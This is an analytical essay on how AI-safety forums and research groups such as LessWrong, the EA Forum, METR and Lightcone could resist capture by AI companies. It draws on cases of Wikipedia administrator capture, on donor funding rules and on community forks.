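Forums with open membership have become harder to moderate because language models can write large numbers of plausible posts. In March 2026 the English Wikipedia prohibited editors from using them to write articles, with narrow exceptions, partly to spare volunteers the work of cleaning up. A forum can instead be stricter with newcomers. In the EA Forum's *Moderator Comments*, a moderator who publicly warned a user explained that the comment alone would not have earned a warning, but that the team has less tolerance for users who haven't yet shown they can engage productively. This saves effort, but it gives an outside critic of the community less leeway than an equally rude regular.

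The Croatian case suggests that who can join matters less than who can become an administrator. Anyone could open an account throughout the capture, but the existing administrators kept control because they chose any new ones.

Fixed terms would have removed them sooner if the elections had been honest, but Kubura used sockpuppets to sway elections. The Chinese Wikipedia had similar trouble, and in 2021 the Foundation banned seven mainland Chinese users. Hong Kong Free Press' *Wikipedia bans 7 mainland Chinese power users over infiltration and exploitation* (2021) lists canvassing in elections among the complaints. One of the seven was an administrator known as Techyan. The user 1233 (2021), who had tried to hold him to account, wrote that Techyan survived two attempts to remove him and avoided answering the complaints for over 180 days. Meanwhile, Techyan's supporters said 1233 supported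 Hong Kong independence.

Term limits also need a supply of successors. The English Wikipedia fell below 500 active administrators in 2019 and had 411 in April 2026. *Fueling Volunteer Growth* (2026) finds the same decline in most of the larger editions and warns that the remaining administrators may burn out. Someone Kharazian and colleagues interviewed described a gentler rule on a medium-sized edition, where administrators can stay indefinitely, but members who have lost confidence in one can start a process that makes him stand for re-election. This seems better than a fixed term for a forum with few volunteers, because it removes only moderators whom members object to.

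Public records similarly add to moderators' work. In *Public moderation logs*, a discussion among users of the forum software Discourse, one participant argued that a public list of deletions would make members trust the staff more. Another replied that moderators would spend more time on each decision, so a forum would need more of them. Members also disagree about how much such a list should contain. On LessWrong, one user thought that a ban should keep people from reading the banned user's comments even in the log, and another said this would punish every reader for one person's offence. If moderators remove a company's critics, readers need to see at least some of what those critics wrote.

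Appeals work only if someone other than the original moderator hears them. Sanger complained that his case had no due process, judge or jury. 404 Media's *Wikipedia Cofounder Larry Sanger Banned From Site for Canvassing* reports that such discussions should stay open for at least 72 hours, but that someone banned him early, and that Wikipedia lifted the ban and then restored it once the time was up. The extra hours didn't change the result, but they mattered to people deciding whether to trust it, because the early ban gave Sanger a fair complaint about a decision that otherwise had clear support.

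Anonymous posting matters most for employees who know something their company would rather keep quiet. Two cases from Wikipedia show how strongly people can want this protection. The expert who investigated the Croatian edition stayed anonymous, and the people who helped Bluerasberry and colleagues report on the 2026 bans asked not to be named, for their own safety. But anonymity also lets a company's staff praise their employer without disclosing that they work there.

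A forum could reduce this problem by having a moderator confirm privately that an anonymous author works where she claims to. If the moderator kept a list of names, someone could steal it or a company could demand it in a lawsuit, as OpenAI did with its critics' messages, so the moderator should check the evidence and keep no copy. If the author keeps one pseudonym, her writing style might identify her years later and expose everything she had posted under that name. Using a separate name for each disclosure is safer, but readers then can't judge her by her record.

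### LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum

LessWrong looks vulnerable by the standards of the Croatian study. Its readers include many of the field's researchers, employers and grant-makers, so it is worth capturing. Its members don't elect the moderators, and much depends on a few people's judgement. One moderator told users that the way to change site policy was to persuade him, and that he gave great weight to the views of two colleagues, one of them Oliver Habryka. He also said he cared most about the opinions of users who share the site's core values and contribute most to its goals. This attitude may resemble that of the Croatian Wikipedia group, but nobody has accused LessWrong's moderators of similar conduct.

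LessWrong is much more open about its moderation decisions than Croatian Wikipedia was. *Meta-tations on Moderation* records that its team promised a public log of deletions in 2018, after the user Said Achmiz objected that both authors and moderators could remove comments without a trace. LessWrong now publishes a log with a column for the reason, but in a run of entries from 2024 the only reason given is that some authors had deleted their own comments. A deletion log also can't show which posts became less visible because a few long-standing users voted them down.

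In 2025 Habryka banned Achmiz. His post announcing the ban drew 399 comments, and in May 2026 another member, Zack M. Davis, published a reply that takes about 50 minutes to read, according to a later copy of LessWrong's *LW Moderation*. A captured forum would be unlikely to host such an argument, but the argument could overturn the ban only by persuading the people who had imposed it.

Habryka has publicly criticised the AI companies for years, so for now LessWrong's critics of the companies have a strong protector. If he left, or came to admire Anthropic, the forum's moderation could change considerably even if its rules stayed the same.

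The Effective Altruism Forum is more formal. Its moderators post warnings and bans publicly, usually with a length and a reason, such as six months for trolling. A charity oversees the moderators, so banned users can complain to someone else, but anyone who influences the charity's leaders could also change how the forum works. Veterans' votes count for more there too.

Both forums could make capture harder with little effort by requiring moderators to explain every deletion in writing, and by letting a banned member appeal once to someone employed by neither the moderators nor an AI company. This person would not need the power to reverse a ban, because publishing a disagreement would discourage moderators from silencing critics unfairly. The forums could also test equal votes among qualified members by recalculating the past year's rankings to see whether posts about AI companies would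 have risen or fallen.

Elections are riskier than Schneider's garden club example suggests. Suppose a forum has 1,000 eligible voters, of whom 250 work at AI companies and another 250 hope to. Half the electorate would be inclined to listen to a candidate who promised to go easy on the companies, even if every voter was honest and no one had canvassed. The Serbian Wikipedia could rely on its members partly because no employer had influence over so many of them. A forum with so many voters tied to AI companies would do better to keep appointed moderators and let members recall them, with a threshold high enough that the companies' employees couldn't reach it alone.

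## Designing a forum's money, disclosure and exits

A forum with good rules for moderators and votes still has to pay its staff, and anyone who provides much of the money can influence the forum by threatening to stop. Groups in AI safety try to prevent this by refusing some donors or publishing who funds them. If that fails, members can leave and start again elsewhere, though people who tried this on other sites have had mixed results.

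### Whose money each group accepts

METR has one of the strictest funding rules. It takes no money from AI companies, and its website says it can't accept donations "made by or at the direction of" their employees. The rule used to be looser. In *elizabethbarnes's quick takes*, METR's founder, Beth Barnes, described a version that allowed gifts from individual employees if they made up less than half of METR's funding and none came from senior decision-makers. In March 2026 METR told Transformer that it refused money from executives and from people it worked with directly on major decisions about risk, but that it was usually stricter in practice. METR's *Why donate?* now states the full ban next to the instructions for giving.

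The words "at the direction of" in METR's rule matter because many Anthropic employees are likely to give through donor-advised funds. The fund sends the money, but the employee chooses who gets it, so the rule covers the gift. In a pooled fund, the managers choose who gets the money. METR accepts money from several pooled funds, including Longview Philanthropy's, and the rule's wording seems to allow this even if some of the money came from AI company staff.

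Suppose a pooled fund gets 60 per cent of its money from Anthropic employees and provides 20 per cent of METR's budget. Anthropic employees would then be paying for 12 per cent of METR's work, though none of them had chosen METR. They would have little direct influence over METR, but the fund's managers would have some, and the managers would not want to upset the people who provide most of their money. METR could ask each pooled fund what share of its money comes from AI company staff, and publish the answers.

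METR's rule also doesn't mention investors or former employees. Former employees may own as many shares as current ones. METR takes grants recommended by the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose largest donor has been Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in Anthropic. Companies also give METR "significant free tokens", meaning free use of their models. METR doesn't count this as funding, but it would have to pay for the tokens if a company stopped providing them.

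Encode, the policy group whose staff member received OpenAI's subpoena over dinner, refuses money from corporations, foreign governments and executives of AI companies. But Encode's *Donate* says the group has received gifts from "rank-and-file employees" at all of the leading AI companies, who want their industry regulated. This rule makes sense for a group that openly campaigns, since an engineer who pays for lobbying that her employer may oppose is unlikely to be trying to buy the group's silence. It would suit METR less well, because people need to believe METR when it reports that a model is safe. The rule also excludes donors by rank rather than wealth, and an engineer who joined early may own more shares than an executive who joined last year.

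A rule that covered only companies would miss a lot, including their executives' personal donations. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them* points out that OpenAI's Greg Brockman and his wife give to a pro-industry political group in a "personal capacity", while OpenAI says it is staying out of the midterm elections.

The Tarbell Center, which pays for journalism about AI and publishes Transformer, refuses money from AI companies and "currently" refuses personal gifts from their employees. Its critics object to its other donors. Semafor's *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* quotes Tarbell accusing OpenAI of trying to discredit its journalists' work. Tarbell said it kept a strict firewall between its funding and what its fellows write. Its rule protects it from AI companies' influence, but it still depends on donors who worry about AI,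 and readers may want to know that.

Epoch AI accepts money from companies but promises to disclose any research sponsorship or data access agreement with industry, which it failed to do properly with FrontierMath. It aims to charge at least as much as industry consultants so that donors don't subsidise its clients. It publishes the amount of nearly every donation of $70,000 or more, but not what companies pay for its work. Readers can learn that OpenAI worked with Epoch on two more projects in 2026, but not how much of Epoch's income came from OpenAI.

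FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, also does paid work for companies that build the most capable AI models. It promises market rates where practical and "strict independence safeguards" on its page *We are committed to transparency*. But in March 2026 Transformer found that FAR.AI, the Center for AI Safety and MIRI had no published policy on donations from AI company employees. A missing policy is weak evidence, since MIRI, for example, wants to stop the companies' main work and probably gets few offers of such donations.

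| | Money from AI companies | Gifts from executives | Gifts from other staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Refuses, but uses free tokens | Refuses | Refuses |
| Tarbell Center | Refuses | Refuses for now | Refuses for now |
| Encode | Refuses | Refuses | Accepts |
| Epoch AI | Accepts for paid work | No rule stated | No rule stated |
| FAR.AI | Accepts for paid work | No published rule in March 2026 | No published rule in March 2026 |

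Funders' staff can also have a financial stake. Coefficient Giving bars its staff from trading shares in companies on a restricted list, but a trading ban doesn't by itself stop them from keeping shares they already own.

Strict rules are expensive. Barnes said METR's fundraising limits how many researchers it can hire, especially with pay at AI companies "skyrocketing". So the companies make independence more expensive for METR just by paying their own staff well.

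### Who pays for LessWrong

LessWrong earns nothing, and Oliver Habryka once estimated that advertising would bring in about $40,000 a year, while the site cost more than $1 million. His nonprofit, Lightcone Infrastructure, published its finances in a December 2025 appeal for donations. Its other big project, a Berkeley conference campus called Lighthaven, cost about $3.6 million in 2025 and earned $3.2 million. LessWrong and smaller projects cost another $1.7 million, and Lightcone also paid $1 million of mortgage interest left over from 2024. Donors covered the $3.1 million shortfall.

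Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, used to provide much of the money. It recommended $4.5 million over two years to Lightcone Infrastructure, according to *Lightcone Infrastructure general support*. In 2023 it recommended a further $2.96 million, also over two years. *Lightcone Infrastructure general support* (2023) describes $370,000 of this as an "exit grant" for work other than LessWrong. Good Ventures, Open Philanthropy's main donor, then decided to stop funding this whole area.

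Eli Rose, who had worked on several of the grants, said Open Philanthropy therefore never decided whether to continue. He thought LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum had been strongly positive for AI safety. Habryka blames the funders' political and reputational worries, and doesn't suggest that LessWrong lost its funding for criticising AI companies. Here too, fear of embarrassment seems a more likely reason than loyalty to Anthropic.

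The Survival and Flourishing Fund was the only large foundation still supporting Lightcone when Habryka wrote his appeal, and its rules limit how much Lightcone gets. About half of the fund's grant advisers have usually had to recuse themselves from decisions about Lightcone, often because they are friends with its staff. Tallinn also helped pay Lightcone's legal settlement with the bankrupt FTX, and in return he withholds half of what the fund recommends for Lightcone until the withheld money totals $1.29 million. He is an early investor in Anthropic and also Lightcone's mortgage lender, which makes him both a major donor to the nonprofit that runs LessWrong and its main creditor. There is no sign that he has used this position to influence the forum, and he also funds some of Anthropic's harshest critics.

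Private donors make up the rest. Lightcone's list of people who gave or strongly recommended giving includes Vitalik Buterin and Jed McCaleb, who both made fortunes in cryptocurrency, as well as Eliezer Yudkowsky, Richard Ngo and Daniel Kokotajlo. One donor who had given $100,000 the year before declined to give again, partly because they found Lightcone's newer projects unexciting. A couple gave about $100,000, roughly double their previous gift.

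Lightcone doesn't appear to have published any rule about gifts from AI companies or their employees. In its appeal, it encourages donors to ask their employers to match their gifts and mentions that Google will match up to $10,000 per employee, so it is in effect inviting small gifts from DeepMind's owner. It also says that it received shares in a private company the year before, but doesn't name the company. These gifts may be harmless, but readers can't check whether they are.

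Habryka has not felt comfortable applying for grants from funding programmes that Lightcone runs, because this could create bad incentives. He also thinks Lightcone's "relatively adversarial stance" towards the AI companies makes it a poor fit to distribute their employees' donations, though he was considering taking on the role because he saw nobody else likely to do it well.

Renting out Lighthaven raises a similar problem. In *Sharing information about Lightcone Infrastructure*, Mikhail Samin (2025) objected that the campus had hosted an event with Sam Altman and that Habryka was willing to rent it to AI companies for recruiting. Some of Samin's friends regretted their donations when they heard this. Habryka replied that he might charge three or four times the usual cost or more, so the company would almost certainly lose more than it gained. That price might well offset the help to the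 company, but Lightcone would also find it hard to lose a tenant who paid that much. Lighthaven's biggest customer, the MATS fellowship, brought in about $1.2 million in 2025, more than a third of the campus's revenue, and was about to move out.

### How much one donor could take away

Lightcone said it needed about $2 million in donations to continue as before in 2026 and hire one or two more people. With only $1.4 million, it could survive by borrowing against a property it owns, which would cost another $100,000 to $120,000 a year in interest and lost income. If donations fell below $1.4 million, Habryka expected to close Lightcone and sell the campus rather than run LessWrong on a much smaller budget.

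If Lightcone raises exactly $2 million, it can therefore lose $600,000, or 30 per cent, before its existing staff lose their jobs. How much of a gift its largest donor could withdraw depends on how large the gift is:

| Largest donor's share | Gift | Amount the donor could withdraw safely |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | $400,000 | All of it |
| 30% | $600,000 | All of it |
| 40% | $800,000 | 75% |
| 60% | $1.2 million | 50% |

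A donor who provides less than 30 per cent can't close LessWrong by leaving, so 30 per cent would be a reasonable limit for any one source. But Lightcone could borrow against the property only once to cover the gap, and a donor who left for good would leave the same gap the following year. Lightcone had less than a month's money in the bank when Habryka wrote his appeal.

Lightcone's actual margin may have been much smaller. By August 2026, the Every.org donation page *Lightcone Infrastructure* showed $1,458,355 from 69 supporters. If Lightcone had received nothing else, it could have lost only $58,355, or 4 per cent, before falling below $1.4 million. The average gift was about $21,000, so three average donors could have closed it by withholding their gifts. Lightcone also raises money in other ways, so this is a worst case.

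A limit on each donor wouldn't be enough if many donors had the same employer. Ten Anthropic employees who each gave 5 per cent of the budget would together provide half of it, and if anger spread through their office, they could all reconsider at once. LessWrong has many readers at AI companies, so refusing all their gifts would probably cost it too much. Lightcone would do better to count gifts from each company's current and recent employees as a single source, publish the total each year, and keep it below 30 per cent of the budget.

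### Three attempts to leave

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman argued that unhappy members of an organisation can either complain or leave. Managers have more reason to listen to complaints from people who could leave. But the people who care most about quality may be the first to leave, which leaves fewer people to complain.

In February 2002 Larry Sanger, then working on Wikipedia, mentioned that its owner, the company Bomis, might start selling advertisements on the site. Most of the Spanish edition's active editors left and started a fork, an independent copy of the project, called the Enciclopedia Libre and hosted at the University of Seville. Wikipedia's free licence let them take the articles with them.

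For a while the fork was the larger encyclopedia, but the Spanish Wikipedia overtook it within about three years and is now far bigger. Wikipedia never sold advertisements, and in 2003 a nonprofit foundation took it over from Bomis. Edgar Enyedy, who led the departure, claimed some of the credit, though Wikipedia's other founder, Jimmy Wales, denied that there had been firm plans for advertising. If Enyedy was right, the editors who left helped keep advertising off Wikipedia, even though they lost their readers.

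The volunteers who ran Freenode had more success. Freenode was a network of chat rooms that many free software projects used to talk to their contributors. In 2017 the entrepreneur Andrew Lee bought the company behind it, and in May 2021, after a dispute over who controlled the network, most of its volunteers resigned together. They opened a replacement, Libera Chat, the same day. Lee said that he was the rightful owner and that the volunteers were attempting a takeover. Freenode then seized hundreds of chat rooms, many of which had only mentioned Libera, and this persuaded more projects to move. Within weeks most of the large projects had replaced Freenode with Libera.

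In 2023 the forum site Reddit announced high charges for outside apps that used its data, and several popular apps said they would have to close. In June, moderators closed more than 8,000 Reddit communities to the public for at least two days. Reddit exempted some moderation tools and apps that help disabled people, but it kept the charges and warned that it could replace moderators who kept their communities closed. Most communities reopened. Some users moved to smaller sites such as Lemmy, but they were few compared with Reddit's tens of millions of daily users.

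Leaving was easiest at Freenode. Anyone could run the free server software, people could connect with their existing programs, and there was hardly any archive to move because a chat room's value lay in who was there. The volunteers had agreed on one destination before they resigned. The Spanish editors also had free software, a free archive and a single destination, but newcomers kept going to the Spanish Wikipedia because its name was better known. Reddit's moderators faced a company that owned the software and controlled the archive, and the people who wanted to leave couldn't agree on where to go.

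### Whether LessWrong's members could leave

LessWrong's software is public, and the Effective Altruism Forum runs on a version of it. But it needs skilled engineers. Lightcone spent about eight months of staff time on a single overhaul in 2025. Habryka told Samin that even a minimal version of LessWrong would cost at least $300,000 a year, and that someone who ran it for free would give up at least $200,000 in other income. A fork could therefore cost about 15 per cent of Lightcone's budget. One rich donor could afford that, but the fork would then depend on that donor from the start.

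The archive is only partly portable. Anyone can read and save the public posts, and GreaterWrong, a separate site that Said Achmiz, the user Habryka banned, helped to build, already displays them. But LessWrong's authors generally keep the copyright in what they write, so a fork would need permission from thousands of people, some of whom left years ago. The Effective Altruism Forum has a better arrangement. Since December 2022, it has published new posts under a licence that lets others copy them with credit. A fork of either site would also lack the private accounts, messages and drafts.

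A shared destination would be the hardest part to replace. In the mid-2010s many of LessWrong's best writers left for their own blogs, and no single site took its place. One critic who commented on Lightcone's appeal would prefer that outcome, because separate blogs have no weighted votes and encourage less groupthink. They are also harder to capture, since no company could win over all of their owners. But newcomers would have trouble finding them, and an argument between two blogs is harder to follow than one in a comment section.

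Lightcone could make leaving LessWrong easier at little cost by publishing a complete copy of the public posts every month and asking authors to put new ones under a free licence. It should also say who would get LessWrong if Lightcone closed. Habryka has promised only that the content would end up "in a fine place". When a forum's owner runs out of money, whoever offers to rescue it can set conditions, and a donor with valuable AI shares could easily afford LessWrong. While it still has a choice, Lightcone could rule out a takeover by any AI company or any group that depends on one.

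Even when critics can leave a forum easily, their leaving can help the side they oppose. Suppose a forum has 400 regulars, including 100 strong critics of the AI companies, and 60 of those critics leave. The critics' share falls from 25 per cent to about 12, and the remaining 40 will find it harder to win a vote or get a fair reading. The 60 would have their own forum, but they might lose the readers they most want to persuade. Sam Marks of Anthropic answered Ngo's attack at length because both use LessWrong, and he might never have read it on a site used only by critics.
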